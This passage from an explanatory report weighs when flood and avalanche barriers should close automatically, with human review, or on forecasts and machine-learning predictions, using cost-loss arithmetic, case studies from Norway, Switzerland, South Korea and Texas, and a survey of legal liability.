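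The designers found two ways to avoid closing the road for every avalanche. The system cancels the alarm if the avalanche stops on the slope. It also uses the daily avalanche forecast to set the minimum size of icefall avalanche that triggers a closure. The threshold is lower on dangerous days, when a small avalanche can set off a much larger one. Lowering it fits the cost-loss rule, since p rises while C and L stay the same. Geopraevent supplied the radar, and its *Avalanche detection with automatic closure and reopening of road and rail* reports that the company switched on automatic closure at the end of January, apparently in 2019, after a test winter.

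Even a real avalanche can cause an unnecessary closure. In tests on a Norwegian road in 2017 and 2018, which Humstad describes in *Radarmålinger av snøskred ved fv. 293 Holmbuktura*, a radar made 88 detections and only three were false alarms. But only three avalanches crossed the road. If the radar had closed the road every time, 97 percent of the closures would have stopped traffic for nothing. They could still have been worthwhile:

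- chance that a detected avalanche crosses the road = 3/88 = 3.4 percent
- harm that justifies a $500 closure = 500 / 0.034 = about $14,700
- chance of a death that gives this harm = 14,700 / 13 million = about 1 in 890

Closing the road on every detection would be worthwhile if an avalanche across the open road had more than a 1 in 890 chance of killing someone. That threshold applies only to avalanches that reach the road. *Real-Time Avalanche Detection with Long-Range, Wide-Angle Radars for Road Safety in Zermatt* (2016) reports 27 avalanches and no false alarms in one winter, but that figure does not show how many reached the road.

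### Closing first and checking afterwards

Norway began closing roads automatically in 1981, according to *Forty Years with Avalanche Detection Systems in Norway* (Humstad, 2024). Ground-vibration sensors switched the traffic signals to red, and a contractor drove out to inspect the road and reset the system. Staff later got cameras and remote access, but they still spent much of their time on harmless events. Weather often caused more than half of the radar detections at Bogelia and other sites, because moving rain or snow can look like an avalanche.

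Since 2023, software at Bogelia has rechecked each detection after the road closes, looking for features that rule out an avalanche, such as movement too high above the ground. If it finds them, the road reopens within one to five minutes, compared with 15 to 60 minutes when the check was manual. The road also reopens automatically if a real avalanche stops at a safe distance, but someone has to inspect the road if the avalanche comes close.

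This avoids most of the trade-off between delay and false closures, because the check happens while traffic is already waiting. A county could do the same at a low-water crossing by letting the arm drop and then having an officer check a camera. Sättele describes the opposite order on the Swiss railway at Kaschirand, where nets with vibration sensors and tripwires detect falling rocks. A traffic controller has 90 seconds to judge the alarm before trains stop. Sättele writes in one sentence that the controller confirms the alarm and in another that trains stop unless the controller has called it false, so it is unclear what happens if the controller does nothing.

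The difference matters if nobody is at the desk, because only a veto window lets the closure go ahead.

### When a veto window is best

The table compares four arrangements at three crossings, each with four floods and ten false closures a year. Approval takes 15 minutes and catches 90 percent of false closures. A two-minute veto window catches 60 percent, because the officer will sometimes look too late. In the last column, the officer checks after the arm drops, which cuts the cost of nine of the ten false closures from $500 to $100. All figures except the Texas death rate are illustrative.

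| Crossing | Close at once | Two-minute veto window | Approval first | Close, then check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy (30 cars an hour) | $5,000 | $54,000 | $390,500 | $1,400 |
| Quiet (one car an hour) | $5,000 | $3,700 | $13,500 | $1,400 |
| Average deaths for Texas | $5,000 | $2,300 | $2,900 | $1,400 |

The veto window is better than both immediate closure and required approval at the quiet crossing and at the average Texas one. Immediate closure is much better at the busy crossing, where even two minutes of delay costs ten times as much as all the false closures. More generally, if H is the yearly harm from each minute of delay and F is the yearly cost of false closures without any review, then with these catch rates the veto window is the best of the three when H is between about 2 and 30 percent of F.

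Closing first and then checking costs least in all three rows, but this depends on most of the cost building up while the road is closed. If $400 of the $500 arises as soon as the arm drops, a later check saves little. The last column then rises to $4,100, and the veto window is cheapest at the quiet and average crossings. Large immediate costs are more likely where stopping suddenly does damage, as with a train or a ship approaching a floodgate, than at a dry crossing where a car only loses two minutes waiting.

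### What if false closures make drivers disobey?

So far the sum counts a false closure as a detour and nothing more. Sättele and her co-authors include its effect on later warnings. They define effectiveness as the share of the risk that a system removes, which in the simplest case is:

- effectiveness = chance of detecting the event × chance that people comply

This method was first applied to the Illgraben, a Swiss valley with frequent debris flows. Five sensors there control lights and sirens at three places where people cross the stream bed, giving them 5 to 15 minutes of warning. There is no road barrier.

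The researchers calculated the chance of detection with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each box stands for an event or a component, such as a debris flow, a sensor reading or a modem. Each box has a table of probabilities that depend on the boxes feeding into it. Setting the top box to "debris flow" gives the chance of an alarm at the bottom, which is the detection rate, and changing it to "no debris flow" gives the false-alarm rate. The sensor tables came from 883 days of records with 44 debris flows, and the failure rates came from suppliers, repair records and expert judgement.

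With the best settings, the system detected 99.5 percent of debris flows and had a 0.025 percent chance of a false alarm on a day without a debris flow. One vibration sensor high in the valley contributed more than the four lower sensors combined, mainly because of its location. Component failures reduced detection by about a third of a percent, but the system depended on a few parts with no backup, including one modem. A county could use the same kind of model to check whether its barrier needs a third sensor or a second radio.

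The calculated effectiveness was 94.2 percent. Almost all of the remaining risk came from people who would ignore the alarm. The researchers set basic compliance at 95 percent, using studies of pedestrians and cyclists at red lights. They then reduced it for false alarms with a curve from an experiment on students. If x is the share of alarms that are false, compliance falls by this factor:

- reduction factor = 1 − 0.66x − 0.34x²

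More sensitive settings would have detected about one more debris flow in every 600, but they would also have produced more than 11 times as many false alarms and reduced effectiveness to 91.2 percent. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) makes a similar change to the cost-loss rule by letting compliance depend on the warning threshold. The best threshold is then no longer simply C/L, because a warning that is justified on its own can lead people to ignore later ones.

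The student curve would overturn the result for the busy crossing. With four real closures and ten false ones a year, x is 10/14, and compliance falls to 34 percent. If an officer removes nine of the false closures, x is 1/5 and compliance is 81 percent. Assuming that the sensor detects every flood:

- harm prevented by closing at once = 34 percent
- harm prevented with 15 minutes of review = 0.81 × 11/12 = 74 percent
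- harm prevented if a two-minute filter removes the same nine = 0.81 × 178/180 = 80 percent

Review would save many more lives than its delay would lose, and a filter would do slightly better. The curve probably exaggerates the effect of false alarms, since the students faced no arm across the road and survey results conflict on whether false alarms change behaviour at all. Still, a county can't conclude from the dollar figures alone that a barrier with many false closures should close without review. Closing first and checking afterwards doesn't solve this problem, because drivers still see the arm drop on a dry road.

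Sättele and colleagues assume that drivers have to obey a closed barrier but can ignore a red light. The first assumption is too optimistic, because some drivers steer round barriers. Evidence from Norway supports the second. Humstad reports that too many drivers there passed the flashing signals at avalanche sites. According to research he cites, some thought a flashing red light meant the signal was broken.

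### A floodgate with six hours to spare

For a floodgate, the delay from human review matters only if it makes the closure late. Suppose a gate has six hours of lead time and takes one hour to close. It needs to close for two real floods a year, and a flood through the open gate would do $20 million of damage. One flood in 10,000 arrives so much faster than expected that a 15-minute delay would keep the gate from closing in time. A false closure costs $10,000 because it holds up boats and traps rainwater.

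- delay harm = 2 × 0.0001 × $20 million = $4,000 a year
- benefit of review = 0.9 × $10,000 = $9,000 for each false closure
- break-even = 4,000 / 9,000 = about 0.44 false closures a year

Human review is worth the delay if the equipment would otherwise close the gate wrongly more than about once every two years. But a wrong refusal can cost much more than the delay. If the officer refuses one necessary closure in 1,000, that adds $40,000 a year and raises the break-even to about five false closures. The Dutch engineers at the Maeslant barrier also worried about this kind of error.

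A rockslide above Preonzo, in southern Switzerland, shows how much a decision with plenty of notice can depend on who makes it. Instruments there alerted experts, who decided whether to evacuate factories and close a road. They ordered an unnecessary evacuation on 7 May 2012 and cancelled it a day later, before about 300,000 cubic metres of rock fell on 15 May. Sättele and colleagues then simulated two decision-makers with a day's lead time:

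- The cautious one evacuated if 20 percent of the sensors predicted a slide for the next day, or if fewer than six still worked.
- The risk-tolerant one waited for 50 percent, or for fewer than three working sensors.

The risk-tolerant rule never had more than an 85 percent chance of evacuating people in time, however many sensors it used. The cautious rule did much better but led to higher evacuation costs. The automatic equipment had a 98.8 percent chance of getting its warning to the experts. Delivering a warning is simpler than predicting the slide, so that figure does not show that a computer would have decided better. But the results suggest that a county should write down when an officer may refuse a closure, because two careful people can read the same evidence differently.

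### Opening a gate above people

When a gate releases water, the dangerous mistake is opening it when it should stay closed. Suppose a control fault wrongly opens a dam gate once in 20 years, someone is in the river below one time in ten, and the surge kills that person half the time. Suppose the gate also has ten proper openings a year, and waiting 15 minutes for review costs $500 each time.

- harm from wrong openings = 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.5 × $13 million = $32,500 a year
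- benefit if review catches 90 percent = about $29,000 a year
- cost of the delay = 10 × $500 = $5,000 a year

Review is worth its delay here, even though the fault is rare. The command to open the gate should wait for approval, because with a veto window an unanswered message would let the gate open. The approval has to control the motor's power supply or a separate lock, so that a programming fault like the one at Cleveland Dam can't bypass it. The exception is when the reservoir is about to spill over the dam, because the delay could then kill people.

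### Ambulances, long detours and one big storm

A figure of $500 for each false closure leaves out ambulances. Suppose that ambulances make 50 urgent trips a year over the crossing, that a false closure lasts an hour, and that the detour kills one delayed patient in 100:

- expected cost = 50/8,760 × 0.01 × $13 million = about $740 for each false closure

This more than doubles the cost of a false closure and lowers the busy crossing's break-even from 870 to about 350. On a road to a hospital, the added cost could be many times higher. Giving crews a key or radio code removes most of it.

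An average also doesn't show how losses are distributed. Thirty drivers who each lose $10 count the same as one household that loses $300 because it has no other road out. The calculation favours faster protection on busy roads, because the harm from delay rises with traffic. Each driver on a quiet road faces the same danger from the water but would get the slower system. A county could set a higher C where people have no other route, and limit the risk to any one driver regardless of traffic.

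The largest error may come from assessing each crossing separately and adding up the results. If one officer reviews 25 alarms in the same storm at five minutes each, the queue raises the average delay to 65 minutes, more than four times the delay in the example. False closures can also happen together. If a radio failure lowers all 25 arms at once, the cost is more than 25 times $500, because the detour round one closed crossing may lead to another. An officer who can see the whole map is most useful then, and could, for example, reopen one dry road as a way out while the other barriers stay down.

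## Should a forecast or a machine-learning model be allowed to close the road?

A barrier triggered by water on the road can't close until the water arrives. At Osong, that would have been too late for people already at the bottom of the underpass. A forecast can close the road while it is still dry, but the county is then relying on a prediction that nobody can check by measuring the water on the road.

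### Lead time and error

A sensor at the road gives the least notice, though it can gain some time from the speed at which the water is rising. If the water is 5 cm deep and a car floats at 34 cm:

- rising 2.7 cm a minute, as in the Busan calculation: 11 minutes left
- rising 2.5 cm a second, as in the Osong calculation: 12 seconds left

A small South Korean radar sensor called WAVE-Surf uses this idea. According to Smart City Korea, a government website, it measures the depth and speed of the inflow in steps of 1 cm and sends a warning when the two together indicate danger. Its developers, at the Korea Institute of Civil Engineering and Building Technology, claim that its signal processing can distinguish water from people and cars, which would remove a common cause of false closures. However, they announced the sensor in 2023, before demonstration tests, and gave no error rates.

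A gauge further upstream gives more notice and still measures water rather than predicting it. Cameron County, in south Texas, is leading a network of 48 stations across the Rio Grande Valley and wants at least 18 more. A county official expects five or six hours' notice, according to KRGV's *$1.2 million flood warning network aims to give residents hours of notice*. The network will send alerts, and people will decide whether to close roads. Short creeks allow much less time. If a flood moves at 2 metres a second, a gauge 3 km upstream gives 25 minutes' notice, and it gives none for rain that falls between the gauge and the road.

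Hydraulic models start from the rain, before the creek has risen. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Development of a Real-Time Flood Prediction and Early Warning System*, built one for underground spaces in a South Korean district that floods often. It combines up to an hour of measured rain with a radar forecast for the next 30 minutes. The researchers assume that most of the measured rain fell late in the hour and that most of the forecast rain will fall early in the half-hour, so the heaviest rain comes all at once. The model then calculates the danger along each escape route as depth times speed:

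- 30 cm of water at 0.5 metres a second = 0.15 square metres a second
- 30 cm of water at 2 metres a second = 0.6 square metres a second

A depth sensor would give the same reading in both cases, although the faster water is far more likely to knock someone over. The worst-case assumption about rain should reduce missed floods but increase false alarms, and the abstract gives no rate for either.

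A machine-learning model can predict depth from past records of rain and water levels, which can give as much notice as a hydraulic model. It can also recognise water in a camera picture, but this gives notice only if the camera points at the stream, because the water has to be in the picture.

| Trigger | Notice before the road floods | Errors it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Water measured at the road | None, or minutes if the device uses the rate of rise | Faults in the sensor |
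| Water measured upstream | Minutes on a short creek, hours on a long river | Rain that falls below the gauge |
| Hydraulic model | Up to an hour or two on a creek | Wrong rain forecast, outdated map, blocked drains |
| Learned prediction | Similar to a hydraulic model | Storms and places unlike those in its records |
| Learned recognition | Usually none | Darkness, rain on the lens, reflections |

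### What is the extra notice worth?

The value of a forecast depends on how quickly the road would close without it. Suppose that a false early closure costs $500 and that a correct one costs nothing extra, because the road was about to close anyway. If B is the harm that closing early prevents and p is the chance that the flood comes, the county should close early when:

- p > 500 / (500 + B)

Based on the death rate used earlier, an open road causes about $40 of harm per minute of flooding at an average Texas crossing and $6,500 per minute at the busy crossing. The table uses the imaginary crossing's closing times of 3 minutes for an automatic barrier and 35 minutes for a crew.

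| Crossing | How it closes now | Harm prevented per flood | Close early if the chance of a flood is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Automatic barrier | $120 | 81% |
| Average | Crew with barricades | $1,400 | 26% |
| Busy | Automatic barrier | $19,500 | 2.5% |

At an average crossing with a working automatic arm, a forecast adds very little, because the arm already closes the road within three minutes. A forecast is more useful as a backup for the water sensor, though it can't help if the arm sticks. If the sensor misses 5 percent of floods, closing early based on the forecast also prevents the harm from those floods, and the 81 percent falls to about 52 percent.

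Forecasts are much more useful where a crew has to drive to the site. At most about one in eight of Bexar County's HALT sites has a gate, so the county could gain more by using forecasts to send crews out early than by using them to close gates automatically.

If the county closes the busy crossing when a well-calibrated forecast gives a 2.5 percent chance of flooding, 39 out of 40 of those closures will be false. Local drivers would soon learn to steer around the arm, so the county would have to set the threshold higher than the 2.5 percent calculated from the dollar figures.

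### Does a forecast close Bexar County's gates?

Bexar County presented a $21 million upgrade in May 2026, and two accounts of it differ on the role of forecasts. Texas Public Radio reported that forecasts already close the gates, while San Antonio Report wrote that they would eventually help staff decide when to close a road early. San Antonio Report's account is probably right about how the system works now.

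In both reports, county manager David Smith described predictive modeling as something still to come. He told San Antonio Report that staff "will have the hydraulic models in place" to work out, for example, that two inches of rain an hour over Polecat Creek would put water over Keller Road within 90 minutes, and could then close the road. Texas Public Radio quotes him saying that the upgrade will make the River Authority's watershed models predictive, but it quotes no official saying that forecasts already move the gates. San Antonio Report describes the new arms as responding to upstream sensors and rising creeks, which means measured water rather than forecasts.

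Earlier plans point the same way. In August 2025, San Antonio River Authority's *June 12th Flooding and the Regional Response* (2025) set out the work in three stages:

- immediately, get every gauge and its communications working again and add more warning levels
- in the short term, install gates that people close by hand and use a new version of the predictive flood model to find where and when roads will flood
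- in the long term, automate the gates

That month, officials expected the whole system to take two years, according to Texas Public Radio's *AI among technologies that could warn San Antonio of future floods* (2025). Texas Public Radio's *Bexar County moves forward on NextGen Flood Warning System* (2025) reported that in December, engineers were still working out which thresholds should trigger an alert. They could have connected forecasts to the gates in the five months before the launch, but that seems unlikely. Texas Public Radio may have described the finished design as if it were already running.

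San Antonio has used forecasts to advise people. The River Authority announced in *SARA Invests in Innovative Flood Forecasting Software* (2014) that it had invested in FloodWorks, a British program that used past floods and weather forecasts to help responders plan a day ahead, with radar updates during the storm. In Government Technology's *San Antonio Announces First Nationwide Implementation of Flood Prediction Software*, an engineer at the authority said of the fire department, "We're doing the technology development; their role is the response."

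People were still closing roads during floods after the 2026 launch. On 26 May, a week after the launch, a television crew filmed submerged vehicles on Ninth Street near downtown San Antonio (Oates and Moreno, 2026, *KSAT crews, viewers capture stalled and submerged vehicles, lightning strikes*). Storms returned in July, and by 4 p.m. on the 15th city staff had barricaded 20 low-water crossings (City of San Antonio, *City Responds to Tornado and Severe Weather*).

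On 1 October, Bexar County got an average of 2.5 inches of rain, and more fell the next day. The county sent 17 crews to patrol known low-water crossings, while city police and public works crews stood ready to barricade roads, according to Texas Public Radio's *Rainy front stalls over I-35, marking a second day of flooding* (2026). The fire department received five water rescue calls. Rescuers pulled out one man who had driven his truck into high water at Seguin Road and Salado Creek.

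None of these accounts mentions a gate that closed because of a forecast, but such closures may still have happened, since reporters write about rescues more than about gates that closed on time. The county could settle the question by publishing, for every closure, the times at which the model predicted the flood, the gate closed and the water reached the trigger level.

### How good is the county's model?

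Smith told San Antonio Report that he was struck by the accuracy of the River Authority's modelling of the June 2025 flood at Beitel Creek. That analysis gave him the idea of using the models to predict floods. But the engineers, unlike a forecaster, already knew how much rain had fallen. The authority's slides also present the results under the heading of high-water marks, which are traces a flood leaves behind and so are not available to a forecaster either. The analysis also put the depth at 2.3 feet on a road where a camera had filmed chest-deep water.

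A hydraulic model also becomes outdated as the land changes. In October 2026, county commissioners funded the first countywide flood study in 20 years, which should be finished in 2027, according to KSAT's *Bexar County commissioners approve first countywide flood study in 20 years* (2026). One of them, Justin Rodriguez, pointed to new subdivisions on the Northwest Side, where roofs and paving stop rain from soaking in. Suppose that 50 mm of rain falls on one square kilometre, and that 30 percent of it runs off open ground and 60 percent runs off a subdivision:

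- water from open ground = 0.05 × 1,000,000 × 0.3 = 15,000 cubic metres
- water from the subdivision = 0.05 × 1,000,000 × 0.6 = 30,000 cubic metres

If the model still has open ground on its map, it predicts half the water that will come down the creek.

Connecting a working model to the gauges would be cheap. The list of San Antonio's needs that Kugle reproduces includes $1,200 per gauge to program action levels from the predictive flood model, or $145,200 for 121 gauges, which is less than the cost of two automatic gates. Finding out whether the forecasts are good enough would take the county far more time than money.

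### What did the AI do in Mapo-gu?

At about 8:45 on 17 July 2024, heavy rain raised the World Cup Stream in Mapo-gu, a district of Seoul. Water began to enter the underpass beside it, and a barrier came down automatically. The district calls the equipment an AI flood prevention system and says it was the first of its kind in any Seoul district. It installed the system in September 2023 because having staff judge the water level and close the old barrier by hand was too slow.

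Asia Business Daily's *Mapo-gu Underpass AI Flood Prevention System Shines During Heavy Rain* describes water-level gauges along the stream and in the underpass, infrared cameras, and software that analyses the video. It reports that the system can also predict floods through "continuous deep learning", a kind of machine learning. But a district official said the barrier had operated "according to water level stages", which sounds like a fixed rule of the kind that has closed roads in Bexar County since 2007.

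Prediction also seems to have contributed little that morning. The danger message and the closure came when water was already entering the underpass, and an ordinary gauge could have triggered both at that point. The cameras may have helped confirm the flood. The article, which relies on the district's own account, omits what the model was trained on, how far ahead it predicts and how often it is wrong.

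Mapo-gu's closure is therefore good evidence that an automatic barrier can replace a slow manual one, but almost no evidence about machine learning. A buyer can test whether such a system needs its learned model by switching off the cameras and prediction software and raising the water at the gauge. If the arm still drops at the same water level, the model isn't needed for that closure.

### Night, rain and unfamiliar streets

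Taiwan plans to use more image recognition. Its second smart flood programme, which has a budget of NT$3.09 billion for 2025 to 2029, includes AI, live flood simulation and the automatic recognition of floods in pictures, according to the Control Yuan. But Yunlin County's pictures are often too blurry for image recognition at night or in heavy rain. Software can sharpen a poor picture, but it can't recover a waterline that the camera didn't capture. The county asked for better cameras and larger subsidies.

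A good average score can hide this weakness. Suppose that researchers test a model on 1,000 pictures of flooded roads. It misses 1 percent of the 950 clear ones and 40 percent of the 50 taken at night in heavy rain. If 80 percent of real floods happen in the bad conditions:

- missed in the test = (9.5 + 20) / 1,000 = 3 percent
- missed in real floods = 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 1 = 32 percent

Infrared cameras like those in Mapo-gu work better in the dark, but raindrops near the lens still scatter the light. A county should therefore ask for separate error rates for clear days, dark nights and heavy rain.

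It should also ask whether the test used streets that were not in the training data. If researchers train a model on most of the pictures from each camera and test it on the rest, the model can score well by learning what those streets look like when they flood. At a new crossing, it may mistake a shadow or wet tarmac for deep water. A fair test keeps whole sites and whole storms out of the training data, since two pictures taken a minute apart in the same storm are nearly identical.

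### What learned models could do better

Learned models have advantages over hydraulic ones. Engineers have to put every drain and culvert into a hydraulic model, and the River Authority's analysis of Beitel Creek left out drainage from streets and construction areas. A model trained on a sensor's records can pick up the effect of a culvert that always clogs, even if the culvert isn't on any map. The county can also refit the model every year as subdivisions spread, without waiting 20 years for a new study.

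A learned model can also be faster than a detailed simulation. Derek Boese, who heads the River Authority, said in August 2025 that AI might help make predictions faster. A detailed simulation that looks 30 minutes ahead but takes 20 minutes to run leaves only ten minutes of warning. Engineers can instead run thousands of imaginary storms through the simulation beforehand and train a model to reproduce the results. The trained model can then produce a forecast within seconds, possibly on a small computer beside the road. The imaginary storms also supply examples of floods larger than any on record, although the model will copy the simulation's errors.

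An imperfect model could still improve on what drivers have now. Bexar County has over 200 marked low-water crossings and more that have no signs, KSAT reported at the launch. The access road at Beitel Creek where water swept cars away had no detection system. A model that missed 30 percent of floods on such a road would still warn crews of the other 70 percent. At Osong, officials had 126 minutes after the phone call to close the underpass and didn't. A mediocre model connected to a barrier might well have closed it.

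These are good reasons to let a model send alerts and dispatch crews soon. They don't show that the county could rely on the model as a road's only protection, because that would require a very low rate of missed floods.

### Why proof takes about 300 floods

Dangerous floods are rare at any one crossing, so evidence of reliability builds up slowly. Suppose a model has caught every one of n floods. Its true miss rate p could still be above zero, and the chance of such a perfect record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

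- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
- p = about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3

After 30 floods without a miss, the true miss rate could be as high as about 10 percent. To show that it is below 1 percent, the county needs about 300 floods without a miss. At four floods a year per crossing, that takes 75 site-years, for example 15 crossings watched for five years. If the system misses one flood, the county needs about 475.

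Even 300 may not be enough, because the floods have to be independent. Fifteen crossings in one county usually flood in the same storms. In five years, they might flood 300 times in only 20 storms. If the radar underestimates the rain in one storm, the model could miss all 15 crossings at once, so the evidence is closer to 20 trials than to 300. With no misses in 20 trials, the upper bound is about 14 percent.

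If the county refits the model every year, its earlier record applies to a version no longer in use. One year at 15 crossings gives 60 floods, which can at best show that the miss rate is below 5 percent. Engineers can replay old storms through each new version, which takes hours instead of years. They have to use storms that the model was not trained on and the forecasts available at the time, because radar data corrected afterwards would make the model look better than it was.

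The county can measure false closures much sooner, because there are many dry days. It can do this before connecting the model to the arm, as it can with a sensor.

A water switch is also far easier to test than a model, because a technician can bring water to the sensor every month but can't create a thunderstorm over a watershed to test the model.

### Close early, but never overrule the switch

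A county can use a model before it has all this evidence if a simple water switch protects the road when the model is wrong. The design needs three rules:

- The arm closes if either the switch detects water at the trigger level or the model predicts a dangerous flood.
- The model can't raise the arm, or cancel or delay a closure that the switch has started.
- The switch works even if the model's computer freezes, loses power or loses its network.

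If the switch misses 5 percent of floods, the model misses 30 percent, and the two fail independently, the barrier stays open in only 1.5 percent of floods. If the model misses every flood, the rate is 5 percent, the same as with the switch alone. A poor model therefore can't cause more missed closures, as long as staff keep maintaining the switch.

It is safer to let the arm drop when the switch trips, then have the model help an officer decide whether to reopen the road. The software at Bogelia in Norway similarly rechecks avalanche detections after the road has closed. If the model instead filtered out the switch's false alarms, such as those from a parked car, before the arm dropped, it could also reject real floods. If the switch misses 5 percent of floods and the model wrongly rejects 2 percent of the rest, the barrier misses 5 + 0.95 × 2 = 6.9 percent.

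This design adds false closures. If the switch causes one a year and the model causes six, drivers will encounter about seven. The county could limit these by restricting the model to recommending closures after, say, three false ones in a season, until staff had found the cause. Reopening after a false early closure is also simpler than reopening after a flood, because if a camera confirms that the road stayed dry, water can't have washed out the roadbed.

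Early closures can also hide a broken switch. If the model always lowers the arm an hour before the water arrives, nobody will notice that the switch has stopped working until the model misses a flood. The controller should keep recording the switch's readings while the arm is down. If another sensor shows water on the road and the switch still reads dry, staff need to repair the switch before the next storm.

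The design suits roads better than floodgates, because a gate that shuts too early can trap rainwater in the town. The Maeslant barrier closes on a forecast, but its staff had 19 hours to stop the closure during storm Pia.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Functional safety and AI systems*, a 2024 technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, distinguishes between using AI to carry out a safety function and using a conventional safety function to keep AI-controlled equipment safe. The model-plus-switch barrier is the second kind. The report also sorts AI techniques by how far existing safety standards can cover them. It gives guidance but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC have since worked on a successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, whose first part covers requirements.

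A county can base its safety case on the switch, the controller and the arm, using the methods of IEC 61508, and leave the model out, but only if the model is properly separate from them. If the model runs on the same processor that reads the switch, a software crash can disable both, and the county would have to show that the model can't interfere with reading the switch. A second processor costs a few dollars, much less than proving that.

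## Who is responsible, and what do the rules require?

The longest final prison sentence for the Osong flood went to the manager of the bridge construction site beside the river, who could not have closed the underpass. South Korea's highest court upheld the six-year sentence in April 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Supreme Court Confirms 6-Year Prison Sentence for Osong Underpass Disaster Site Manager*. The charges included professional negligence resulting in death. Another defendant, apparently the head of the team that supervised the work, had a six-year sentence cut to four on appeal, and Financial News (2026) reports that this sentence is also final.

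A court in Cheongju later gave the site manager another 18 months, partly for breaking the law on rivers. It also convicted four colleagues. One got two years in prison and three got suspended sentences, according to SBS, a South Korean broadcaster. The court fined the contractor 120 million won (about $87,000), roughly the price of one automatic gate in San Antonio. Segye Ilbo's *Two Years' Imprisonment for Those Responsible for the Underpass Disaster* (2026) reports that this was the legal maximum. The judge said the defendants had not even known in 2021 that they were cutting into a levee.

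These criminal sentences concern the levee, and the cases about leaving the road open have moved more slowly. Government inspectors referred 34 officials for investigation within two weeks of the flood, according to Asia Business Daily. Prosecutors eventually charged 45 defendants, including two companies and Lee Beom-seok, then mayor of Cheongju, but only 11 had received a judgment three years after the flood. Prosecutors did not charge Kim Young-hwan, then governor of the province that supervised the underpass. The families appealed that decision and were still waiting in July 2026, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *Third Anniversary of the Osong Disaster* (2026).

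South Korea also has an offence for deaths among users of public facilities, under which the head of the responsible body can be prosecuted. Asia Business Daily's *Osong, No Traffic Control Despite Flood Warning* explains that prosecutors have to prove a defect in how that body managed the facility. This kind of offence suits automatic barriers better than a charge against the officer on duty, because the important mistakes may have been made years earlier. If a barrier at Osong had been set to close at 15 cm, it could have worked as designed and people could still have drowned. Prosecutors would then have had to find out who put the sensor in the underpass instead of at the river.

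The Busan underpass case is a closer precedent for a missed closure, since no levee failed there. In June 2024 the Supreme Court confirmed the acquittal of four officials, including the city's disaster response director and the district's deputy mayor, according to Asia Business Daily's *Supreme Court Confirms Not Guilty Verdict and Sentence Reduction for Officials*. It upheld reduced sentences for four other district officials, so the only convictions that stood were at the lower of the two levels of government.

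### What did the county know?

American claims over flooded roads are usually for money, and the public body is often immune. In *City of Corsicana v. Stewart* (2008), the parents of two children who drowned at a low-water crossing sued the Texas city that managed it. The city knew the crossing tended to flood in heavy rain, but the Texas Supreme Court rejected the claim because there was no evidence that the city actually knew the road was under water at the time of the accident.

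A sensor changes the evidence of what the county knew. If it records 40 cm of water at 2:10 and a car enters at 2:30, the log shows that the county's own equipment had detected the danger. A court would still have to decide whether a reading nobody opened counts as the county's knowledge. But a county could reasonably fear that installing a sensor makes the county easier to sue. That creates a bad incentive not to measure the water, and it is worst for sensors that only report, because they create the record without closing the road.

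The Texas Tort Claims Act has a separate rule for road signs, signals and warning devices. The government is generally immune if it made a discretionary choice not to install one. It is also immune if a device is absent or malfunctions, unless it fails to correct the problem within a reasonable time after notice. A county would probably be immune if a barrier arm jammed ten minutes before a driver arrived, but its position would be much weaker if the controller had been reporting the same fault for three weeks.

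Graytown Road would be harder to classify. The county removed the arm itself, so it needed no notice that the arm was missing. The victims' lawyers could call that an uncorrected absence, while the county could call it a discretionary choice not to have an arm there.

Even a successful claim costs a Texas county little compared with the harm. The Act limits a county's liability to $100,000 for each person and $300,000 for each event. At the busy crossing in the earlier calculation, 15 minutes of review causes 0.03 deaths a year:

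- harm at $13 million per death = $390,000 a year
- the county's legal exposure at $100,000 per death = $3,000 a year
- false closures that would justify review, counting only that exposure = 3,000 / 450 = about 7 a year, instead of 870

A county that considered only its legal costs would therefore keep human review at a crossing where the delay kills people. Hays County gave liability as one of its reasons for rejecting automatic gates. That concern is understandable, but because of these caps, the design with less liability is not necessarily the safer one.

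False closures should produce fewer claims, because most drivers lose only a few minutes. The exception is when a closure delays an ambulance and the patient dies. The family would have to show that the detour caused the death, and in Texas the same rule on malfunctions would apply. If the arm had been closing on dry roads for months, the county's repair log could help their case.

The federal government has broader protection for its flood works because the Flood Control Act of 1928 exempts it from liability for damage from floods or floodwater. After Hurricane Katrina broke through New Orleans's floodwalls in 2005, residents sued the Army Corps of Engineers, which had built the walls. In 2008 a federal judge dismissed claims over the 17th Street Canal because of the 1928 law, although he criticised the Corps severely. A separate claim over a shipping channel succeeded at trial, but an appeals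 court rejected it in 2012 on the grounds that the Corps's choices were discretionary.

### When the maker or installer is at fault

Government immunity does not normally protect the company that sold the sensor. An injured driver can sue the maker over a defective product or the installer over careless work. Both are likely to blame the county's maintenance, which may be a good defence when the equipment is cheap. A maker can state in its terms that a $300 street sensor is for monitoring only. If the county then connects it to a barrier, the county has chosen to use it for something the maker never promised.

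In the European Union, a new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products sold after 9 December 2026. A victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can also order the company to disclose evidence. Disclosure matters for a learned model because an outsider can rarely tell why the model made its prediction just from seeing whether a barrier is open or closed.

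### Japan's rule for people who close gates by hand

Japan has addressed personal blame most directly, though for gates operated by people rather than machines. Many of its river gates depend on contractors or neighbourhood associations. According to its first follow-up report (2025), the internal affairs ministry examined 92 gates with written contracts and found that for 78 of them, neither the contract nor any other operating rule specified who was liable if a flood damaged the property behind the gate. Another ten gates had only verbal agreements.

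In July 2023 the internal affairs ministry recommended two changes to the rules for these gates:

- If a gate is not closed and a third party suffers damage, the river authority should in principle bear the liability, unless the operator was grossly negligent.
- If closing the gate becomes unsafe, operators should put their own escape first, even if the gate is still partly open.

The transport ministry, which oversees river authorities, adopted a narrower version of the liability rule. It asked authorities to state in contracts that operators are not personally responsible for flood damage if they retreated in accordance with the operating rules. This wording does not clearly protect an operator who stays and makes an honest mistake, and it does not commit the authority to paying the victims.

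The table shows how many gates had each rule, using figures from the internal affairs ministry. "Local" means gates run by prefectures and large cities.

| Rule | October 2023 | July 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability clause, national gates | 266 of 671 (40%) | 565 of 565 | Complete |
| Liability clause, local gates | 794 of 2,192 (36%) | 1,277 of 1,785 (72%) | 1,322 of 1,743 (76%) |
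| Retreat rule, national gates | 755 of 826 (91%) | 771 of 771 | Complete |
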